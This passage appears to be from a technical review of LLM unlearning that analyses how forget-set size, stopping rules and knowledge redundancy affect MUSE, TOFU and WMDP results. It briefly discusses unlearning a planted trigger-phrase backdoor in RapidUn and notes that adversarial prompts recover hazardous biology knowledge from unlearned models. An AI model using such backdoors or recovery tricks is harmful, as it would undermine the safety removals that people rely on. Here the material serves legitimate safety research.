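Without a retain term, both losses reduce the model's utility to zero within one epoch. If these results come from the 0.8-million-token set, the collapse takes about 12 steps, and utility cannot fall further at larger sizes. If they come from the 3.3-million-token set, it takes at most 50 steps, and the smaller sets might leave some utility. The faster collapse is plausible because both methods also scored zero on books after one epoch, which is about 17 steps on 1.1 million tokens, though with a different base model.

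These two curves therefore cannot be used to test whether bounded losses scale better, because two methods with zero utility look equally bad whatever their losses do afterwards. The result does show that a bounded loss does not protect a model that collapses before the updates weaken. NPO's failure may also be partly due to the original MUSE code, where the NPO loss does not match the published formula.

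The four methods with a retain term still have utility to lose, so only their curves can show the effect of forget-set size. At the one size in the table, the choice of retain term matters more than NPO's bounded loss. With the KL penalty, gradient ascent and NPO differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the three scores. With ordinary retain training, NPO keeps 13 more points of utility than gradient ascent but answers far more questions about the forgotten articles. It may have kept more utility partly because it removed less knowledge.

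Small differences between forget-set sizes would be hard to interpret because the 95% confidence intervals for utility extend about five points either way. These intervals reflect only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs.

### A stopping rule that does not fit the results

Three methods in the table reach epoch 10 with utilities between 40.5 and 45.4. Lee and colleagues state that a run ends once utility drops below the reference model's 55.0. Under that rule, each of the three would have had to stay at 55.0 or above for nine epochs, then lose 10 to 15 points in the tenth. Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training would have had to lose about 28 points in its seventh epoch.

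The books results raise the same doubt. The two methods with a KL penalty ran for four and five epochs, which the rule allows only if utility first rose by more than seven points. Such a rise is unlikely because the penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. Lee and colleagues probably chose these epochs another way.

The paper gives no separate stopping rule for the size sweep. The released code lets the user set the number of epochs, but its instructions include neither a command for the sweep nor a rule for choosing the saved model. Larger forget sets would get more steps whether training ran for a fixed number of epochs or stopped after the first.

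Klochkov trains until verbatim recall of the forget set falls to the reference model's level, then measures utility. This rule would suit a size sweep better, because it would compare the utility lost at each size for the same level of forgetting. Recall would need frequent checks during training, since Klochkov's gradient ascent and NPO runs overshot the target of 21.8 and ended at zero.

### Forgetting, privacy and books

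A method can have a good utility curve without unlearning anything. In Lee and colleagues' main results, a task-vector method kept a utility of 55.8, the best of the eight methods they tested, but its models answered questions about the forget-set articles slightly better than the original model did. The method was not in the size sweep, but it would have produced an excellent utility curve. The released evaluation script measures verbatim recall, answers to forget-set questions, privacy leakage and utility, so anyone repeating the sweep can report all four.

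Privacy leakage is especially likely to change with the length of a run. An attacker tries to tell forgotten articles from unseen ones by how probable the model finds their text. The attack's success is the area under its ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, and the benchmark compares it with the reference model's:

$$\text{leakage} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

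The target score is zero. Before unlearning, the model scores −99.8 because it assigns unusually high probability to the forget-set articles. Unlearning raises the score and can push it past zero. A large positive score means that the model assigns the articles unusually low probability.

The privacy score can depend heavily on training settings. With a KL penalty, gradient ascent and NPO both scored about −96 in Lee and colleagues' runs, but 92 and 89 in Klochkov's. In a size sweep, a method might therefore look private at one size only because its score happened to end near zero. Gradient ascent without a retain term scored 5.2 on news, just outside the benchmark's acceptable range of −5 to 5, even though the model could no longer answer anything.

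The sweep also leaves out books, where the forgotten and retained texts differ more. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a method based on low-rank weight changes, compared word frequencies in the two sets. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.96 for news and 0.39 for books. *BLADE* suggests that the close resemblance between forgotten and retained news articles makes unlearning harder for every method.

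That explanation is reasonable, but Lee and colleagues' results do not consistently follow the overlap. With ordinary retain training, after a single epoch on books, gradient ascent kept a utility of 10.7 and NPO kept 22.8, both lower than on news. The comparison with TOFU is even weaker. *BLADE* reports that forget01 and its retain set share only 3.5% of their combined vocabulary, but 40 short answers could not contain most of the retain set's vocabulary even if the topics were identical. This measure of overlap rises automatically with forget-set size, so it cannot explain the effect of size without a correction.

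### One large request or four smaller ones

A developer may have to remove 3.3 million tokens in parts. Lee and colleagues give the example of two people whose deletion requests arrive 31 days apart. If the law allows 30 days for each, the developer must finish the first request before the second arrives. To simulate successive requests, Lee and colleagues split the largest news forget set into four parts of about 0.8 million tokens and unlearned them in turn. The model's utility tended to fall significantly with each request.

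At a fixed number of epochs, both procedures involve the same amount of training. Ten epochs on the whole set take about 500 steps, and ten epochs on each of four parts also take about 500 in total. But the single run trains on every article in each epoch, while the sequential run finishes training on the first part about 380 steps before the end. The model could therefore regain some knowledge of that part during later requests. Lee and colleagues measured only utility and would not have detected this.

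The methods may also reset their reference model at each request. If NPO compares the model with its state at the start of the current request, its updates return to full strength every time. A KL penalty measured from the latest model would allow a little more drift from the original with each request. If the penalty limited the loss to five points per request, the total loss could reach 20 points after four requests. Always comparing with the original model would prevent this, but the penalty would then also resist the earlier forgetting wherever retained and forgotten articles are similar.

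Klochkov repeated the sequential test and found that utility held up well over all four requests. He tested NPO with a KL penalty and mean teacher, a method from 2017 that penalizes the model for moving away from a slowly updated average of its own earlier weights. Because the average follows the model, the model can move a long way in small steps. Klochkov pairs mean teacher with a new forgetting loss, which for each token is

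$$-\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct token. This loss has a floor of zero, and its gradient is *p*/(1 − *p*) times that of gradient ascent. The push is 99 times as strong at a probability of 0.99, equal at 0.50, and about a hundredth as strong at 0.01.

Both methods took their retained text from OpenWebText, a public dataset of web pages, instead of the benchmark's own retained articles. Klochkov gave each request as many training steps as a run on the whole forget set. For NPO, that was about 200 steps per request and 800 in total, so the model kept its utility through four times as much training as in a single removal.

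Klochkov credits the larger supply of retained text. This is plausible because each batch is a fresh sample, so the model rarely sees the same text twice. However, web text also differs in kind from the forgotten news, and a KL penalty on it may interfere less with forgetting than a penalty on similar news articles. Klochkov's runs also gave the forgetting loss a weight of only 0.05 and raised the learning rate slowly. NPO's 200-step run on the whole forget set ended just as the rate reached its full value. Repeating the test with 1.6 million tokens of web text would show whether the amount matters.

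The results on the whole forget set agree with the earlier comparison of bounded and unbounded losses. With the same web text and KL penalty, gradient ascent kept a utility of 50.7 and NPO kept 50.1. Klochkov did not include gradient ascent in the sequential test, so it is unknown whether the two methods differ over several requests.

Klochkov also found damage that the MUSE utility score does not measure. One version of mean teacher lowered the score on questions about the forgotten articles from 64.2 to 24.8, while utility fell only from 55.2 to 51.3. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 40.0% to 19.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When he fine-tuned a model unlearned in this way on unrelated instructions, its MMLU accuracy recovered from 33.2% to 40.8%, and its score on the forgotten articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. Much of the apparent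 forgetting was therefore a loss of the ability to answer questions. The same problem could occur in a test of increasing forget-set sizes even if the utility score stays flat.

### Reruns with newer methods

A method that does well at the standard size may do badly at a larger one. *BLADE* reran both tests against PDU, the strongest existing method on the news benchmark. PDU's combined score, a harmonic mean, was 0.005 at four times the original size, and in the sequential test it fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests. As with model utility, a harmonic mean this low does not show what went wrong. *BLADE*'s own method ranked second on the standard news test but did better than PDU on both harder tests.

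Methods that don't change the model's weights avoid the damage that builds up over extra training steps. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to intervene while the model is running. As the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, the model kept high scores on retained knowledge and low scores on forgotten knowledge. The settings were those that had worked best on the standard news test, so separate tuning for each size does not explain the stability.

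Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust the model's output instead. They wanted to test financial forecasts on past data without letting the model use what it knows about later events. Their method fine-tunes one small model on the material to forget and another on material to retain. For each possible next token, it changes the large model's score, or logit, to

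$$\ell_{\text{adjusted}} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{retain}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

Suppose a forgotten article named Halloran as a town's new treasurer. The large model gives "Halloran" a score of 5 and another name a score of 2, so its probability of choosing "Halloran" is 95% if these are the only choices. The small forget model gives the two names 4 and 1, and the small retain model gives both 1. With *α* = 1, both adjusted scores are 2, so the large model is equally likely to choose either name. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a later paper on the method, describes the aim as approximating the reference model's output without training that model.

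Merchant and Levy reran the size sweep and the sequential test, and added questions about the original forget set, which Lee and colleagues had omitted. They asked these questions and measured retained utility after each increase in size and each new request. The questions matter for their method because further training of the small forget model could overwrite what it learned from the first articles, and the large model would then start answering questions about them again. They report strong performance on both tests, but they plot the results as distances from the reference model without listing the values. They also chose *α* by finding the setting closest to the reference model, a model that a developer with a real request would not have.

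This method avoids training the large model, but it has to run two extra small models for every token it generates. By Merchant and Levy's formula, a 7-billion-parameter model with two 1.3-billion-parameter helpers can generate about 29 million tokens before the method uses more compute than ten epochs of gradient ascent on the smallest news set. On the largest set, it can generate about 193 million. (Both figures assume ten epochs of training for the helpers and 1.6 million retained tokens.) The method therefore uses less compute relative to gradient ascent as the forget set grows, though a busy chatbot would soon pass either limit. The large model's weights still contain the forgotten articles, so anyone who can run it without the adjustment can recover them.

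## Number of examples and amount of knowledge

Forget-set size can mean the number of examples the unlearning algorithm receives or the amount of knowledge the model must lose. In TOFU, the two rise together because each added author brings more question-answer pairs. Other tests vary only one, which helps show which affects the result.

### Fewer articles on the same subject

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the unlearning task the same but gave the algorithm only part of the forget set. A coreset is a small subset that works as well as the whole set. They tested RMU and NPO on MUSE and on WMDP, whose forget sets are articles on biology and cybersecurity. The standard WMDP forget set has 600 articles in each field, so a 5% subset has 30 per field.

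The table shows how often the chat model Zephyr-7B then correctly answered WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. Each question has four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The last two rows give scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after unlearning biology. Results for the subsets are averages over five random draws.

| | Untouched | 600 articles | 60 articles | 30 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
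| RMU, biology questions | 64.7% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| NPO, biology questions | 64.7% | 25.9% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| RMU, cybersecurity questions | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| NPO, cybersecurity questions | 44.5% | 31.8% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| RMU, MMLU | 58.5% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| NPO, MMLU | 58.5% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 54.1% |

Unlearning with 30 articles worked about as well as with 600, but only with more epochs. It did not with RMU's usual single epoch. RMU ran for one epoch on the full set, ten on 60 articles and twenty on 30 articles, so each run processed 600 articles in total. The NPO runs on WMDP were also equal in length. Six articles were almost enough for RMU after more than 70 epochs, while NPO needed about 30 articles.

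Careful selection of the articles hardly helped. Pal and colleagues compared random draws with three rules:

- **GraNd** takes the articles that produce the largest gradients during unlearning.
- **Moderate** groups articles by the model's internal representations and takes those at a middling distance from the centre of their group.
- **Min-K% Prob** looks at the least likely 40% of tokens in each article and takes the articles where those tokens are most probable, a sign that the model has memorized the text.

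The gains over random selection were mostly within the variation between random draws.

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. They had a language model pick out the words related to biology, chemistry and disease in a subset, then ran unlearning on those words alone for 300 epochs. This produced most of the drop in accuracy. The same keywords recur across articles, so a random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of the keywords in the full set. If RMU disrupts the model's activations on "pathogen" in one article, it probably disrupts them in the others too.

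A size sweep on WMDP therefore gives little information about larger deletion requests. The curve would be nearly flat if every run used the same number of steps. Using the same number of epochs instead would make unlearning on the small sets look too weak, only because those runs were short.

Unlearning with all 600 articles may still make forgetting last longer than unlearning with a subset. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on unrelated maths problems, the models unlearned with a subset regained the biology knowledge faster. But adversarial prompts recovered 19 to 22 points of accuracy from RMU models, whether they had been unlearned with a subset or with all the articles.

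### The same test on books and news

On MUSE, the effect of using a subset depends on the text and the score. The table gives the RMU results, again with the same total amount of training at every size.

| RMU | Verbatim recall, forget set | Answers, forget set | Privacy leakage | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Books** | | | | |
| Untouched model | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3 | 67.0 |
| Full forget set | 5.4 | 18.7 | −17.0 | 40.3 |
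| 10% of it | 4.3 | 23.9 | −12.8 | 56.7 |
| 5% of it | 4.0 | 19.4 | −18.6 | 54.6 |
| **News** | | | | |
| Untouched model | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Full forget set | 21.0 | 54.7 | 1.8 | 44.8 |
| 10% of it | 30.0 | 18.9 | −38.9 | 50.2 |
| 5% of it | 20.2 | 13.0 | −16.4 | 40.9 |

On books, unlearning the full forget set reduced retained utility by 27 points, compared with 10 to 12 for a subset, while the amount of forgetting was similar. This is some of the best evidence that a larger forget set can do more harm at equal run length, although the full-set result has no error estimate. On news, utility shows no such trend. The low scores for answers about forgotten news articles are unreliable because their standard deviations between draws are about 20 points.

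When RMU had only a subset of the news articles, privacy leakage moved away from its target of zero, perhaps because the algorithm never processed most of the articles. The effect is clearer with NPO. With 10% of the articles, NPO lowered verbatim recall to 20.5, about the reference model's level, but leakage stayed at −99.6. A developer might accept this result if they want to stop the model from reciting articles, but not if they want to remove all trace of them.

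The NPO news runs also complicate the earlier argument about run length. The run on the 10% subset lasted five epochs and the run on the full set lasted ten, so the shorter run processed a twentieth as much forget-set text. But retained utility ended at about 38 in both, possibly because it dipped early in the longer run and later recovered, as in some TOFU runs.

### Why a subset may not work on TOFU

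Pal and colleagues left TOFU out because its p-value separates methods poorly above 0.1. *Confess What You Know* reports results suggesting that unlearning only a subset of the forget set would work poorly on TOFU. Llama-2-7B was trained on ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 invented authors, and gradient ascent then targeted only five of the ten. Before unlearning, the model gave the right answers a probability of about 0.995 per token. After 60 steps, this had fallen to 0.31 for the targeted answers, 0.62 for the other five, and 0.66 for answers about authors who weren't targeted.

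The model thus forgot untargeted answers about the 20 authors hardly more than it forgot answers about everyone else. Forgetting where an author was born did not make it forget the author's mother's occupation. A larger TOFU split therefore gives the model more knowledge to forget, whereas a larger WMDP split mostly repeats the same vocabulary.

### One behaviour or many facts

More examples can even make unlearning easier if they all show the same thing. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 instructions. A tenth of these contained a trigger phrase and had an irrelevant science-fiction story as the answer, so the model learned to produce such stories in response to prompts containing a trigger. They then gave each unlearning method 10 to 80 of the poisoned examples, always with 120 clean ones to protect normal behaviour.

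The table shows the share of triggered questions that still got a science-fiction answer, and perplexity on clean answers, where lower is better. Both methods use gradient ascent with a retain term. RapidUn also weights each example by its estimated influence on the other poisoned and clean examples.

| Poisoned examples in the forget set | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, science-fiction answers | 39% | 31% | 25% | 19% |
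| Gradient ascent, clean perplexity | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| RapidUn, science-fiction answers | 24% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| RapidUn, clean perplexity | 45.0 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

Before unlearning, the model gave a science-fiction answer to 84% of triggered questions. Making the forget set eight times larger halved gradient ascent's failure rate and barely changed the resulting model's perplexity. The model still has only one behaviour to unlearn, and each new example gives the algorithm a better sample of it.

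Longer training is unlikely to be the main reason. Each run lasts two epochs and draws three clean examples for every poisoned one. If each epoch has as many draws as there are examples in the clean and poisoned sets combined, the number of poisoned draws rises only from 65 with the smallest forget set to 100 with the largest. Each poisoned example is then drawn about 1.3 times on average, down from 6.5, so variety probably matters more than repetition.

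In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept both sets the same size but chose clean examples that were more similar to the poisoned ones. Perplexity under gradient ascent rose from 45.2 to 48.5, a far larger change than across the whole range of sizes tested.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, removed separate facts instead. They took real facts from a knowledge graph, a database of relations such as "this firm created this building", and kept only those the model already affirmed with confidence. They measured utility as the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. When they increased the forget set from 50 to 100 facts with Llama-3-8B, they report that utility held fairly steady at first but degraded more as the set grew. They plot this result but don't give the values.

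Each fact added in this test is one more for the model to forget, and forgetting it can damage neighbouring facts. Run length could also contribute. Wei and colleagues choose a checkpoint only at the end of an epoch. With a batch size of 8, an epoch takes about 6 steps on 50 facts and 12 on 100, so a larger forget set means more steps before the first chance to stop. They take the last epoch at which utility exceeds 0.8. In the main test on 200 facts, with the same model and training format, this rule selected the first epoch for gradient ascent.

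The number of target facts can also understate how much knowledge the algorithm must remove. After one unlearning run, the model no longer confidently affirmed that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A language model acting as judge could infer the forgotten fact from these two statements. To block this inference, the algorithm would also have to remove at least one of them.

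### What the model knew beforehand

An example that the model never learned adds to the size of the forget set but not to the knowledge the model has to lose, though it can still do harm. *Confess What You Know* first ran gradient ascent for 60 steps on 100 targeted pairs, five for each of 20 authors. A second run of 60 steps kept those pairs and added 100 that the model had never seen about the same authors.

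| | Before unlearning | 100 learned pairs | 100 learned and 100 never-learned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted learned answers, probability | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Retained authors, probability | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Retained authors, wording score | 0.991 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Real authors, probability | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

Doubling the forget set removed almost no further knowledge but lowered the probability of retained answers much further. The wording score changed much less, so the model's confidence in the right words declined more than its ability to write them.

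For a small step with learning rate *η*, the rise in the retained loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\left(g_{\text{learned}}\cdot g_{\text{retain}} + g_{\text{never}}\cdot g_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

where each *g* is the average gradient of the loss on one group of examples. The halves appear because the two groups in the forget set are equally large. The second product was much larger than the first throughout the run, so the never-learned examples caused most of the damage.

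One reason, suggested by the earlier classifier example, is that gradient ascent starts with small updates on an answer the model has learned but makes large ones from the first step on an answer it never learned. Because the model has no specific memory of the never-learned answer, the large updates probably change what it uses for all such answers, including those about retained authors.

*Confess What You Know* also compared three forget sets that were made for TOFU authors without access to the training data. Unlearning raised the retained loss by 0.11 when 54% of the requested facts were outside the original training data, by 0.31 at 68%, and by 3.53 at 91%. The sets also differ in how their questions were made, so the share of facts outside the training data may not explain the whole difference.

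Even when a model knows all the facts, sets of the same size can differ in how hard they are to remove. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions about real-world facts, ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They fine-tuned each model on all the facts, then removed equally large sets from the top or bottom of the ranking. After gradient ascent on 1,160 facts, Llama-3.1-8B's wording score on retained questions was 41% when the forgotten facts were popular and 87% when they were rare. On retained questions about the same subjects as the forgotten facts, the scores were 32% and 84%.

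This comparison does not hold the amount of forgetting constant. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, from 0.42 to 0.16 on popular facts but only from 0.41 to 0.31 on rare ones. Part of the additional damage may therefore come from the greater forgetting of popular facts.

Gemma-7B gave nearly the opposite result with gradient ascent. Its wording score on popular facts fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, with no loss on retained questions. On rare facts it fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and the retained score dropped from 0.50 to 0.40. The starting score of 0.46 suggests that Gemma had learned only about half of the rare facts, so the forget set may have contained many never-learned examples, the kind that did so much harm on TOFU. With RMU, however, removing popular facts did more damage to Gemma than removing rare ones, so popularity alone does not predict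 the damage.

The number of training examples per fact also affects how firmly a model remembers it. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and fine-tuned it on sets of 20 to 200 questions about one invented person. With more questions, the model reproduced the person's details more accurately. Models trained on two existing image benchmarks got few of these kinds of details exactly right, so unlearning tests on those benchmarks partly measure the removal of facts the models never learned.

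Kwon and colleagues' own benchmark has 20 invented people with 100 question-answer pairs each, so forget sets of 5% to 20% cover one to four people. At 20%, the forget set has 400 pairs, as many as forget10, but forget10 covers 20 authors.

### Two forget sets of 400 examples

Suppose one benchmark has a forget set of 400 separate facts, and another has 20 facts that each appear in 20 phrasings. The model knows all the facts equally well. Gradient ascent runs for five epochs with TOFU's batch size of 32.

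| | 400 facts, one phrasing each | 20 facts, 20 phrasings each |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in five epochs | 62 | 62 |
| Visits to each fact in five epochs | 5 | 100 |
| Steps until each fact has had about five visits | 62 | 3 |
| Facts in a random 5% subset | 20 of 400 | about 13 of 20 |
| Shift on a retained answer after five epochs | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Shift after about five visits to each fact | 1.0 | 0.2 |
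| Effective number of independent questions | 400 | about 25 |

The two rows on shifts extend the earlier illustration of interference, in which each forgotten example moves the log-odds of a retained answer by 0.05 over five epochs. Here the direction of the shift varies randomly between facts but is the same for all phrasings of one fact. The typical total shift is then 0.05 × √400, or 1.0, for 400 separate facts and 0.05 × 20 × √20, or about 4.5, for 20 facts with 20 phrasings each. If the retained answer starts at a probability of 0.88, a harmful shift of this size lowers it to 0.73 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

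With equal epochs, the forget set that contains less knowledge does more damage, because training repeats the same 20 facts. If the run stops after training on each fact about five times, the order reverses and the retained answer keeps a probability of 0.86. Either benchmark could look harder, depending on when training stops.

The last row affects forget quality. If the truth ratios for two phrasings of the same fact have a correlation of *ρ*, then 20 phrasings of each fact carry roughly as much information as

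$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{400}{1+19\rho}$$

independent questions, or about 25 at *ρ* = 0.8. With 400 independent questions, a KS distance of 0.12 gives a p-value of 0.006, a clear failure. With 25, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.24. An experimenter who enters 400 into the test for the rephrased set would therefore reject many models that differ from the reference model only by chance.

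A benchmark should report how many distinct facts the forget set contains, how many people or topics they concern, and how many phrasings each fact has. For each fact, it should also give the probability of the correct answer under the model before unlearning and under a model that never saw the fact, so that readers can see how much there was to forget. It should also report the similarity between the forget and retain sets, preferably measured on the model's gradients.

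Designers can also test whether the examples are redundant by unlearning a random half of the forget set for as many steps as the whole set would get, then scoring the used and unused halves separately. If the model forgets both halves equally well while keeping its retained knowledge, the unused half adds examples but little new knowledge. If unlearning harms the model's knowledge of the unused half no more than its knowledge of the retained data, doubling the forget set roughly doubles the knowledge the model has to forget.
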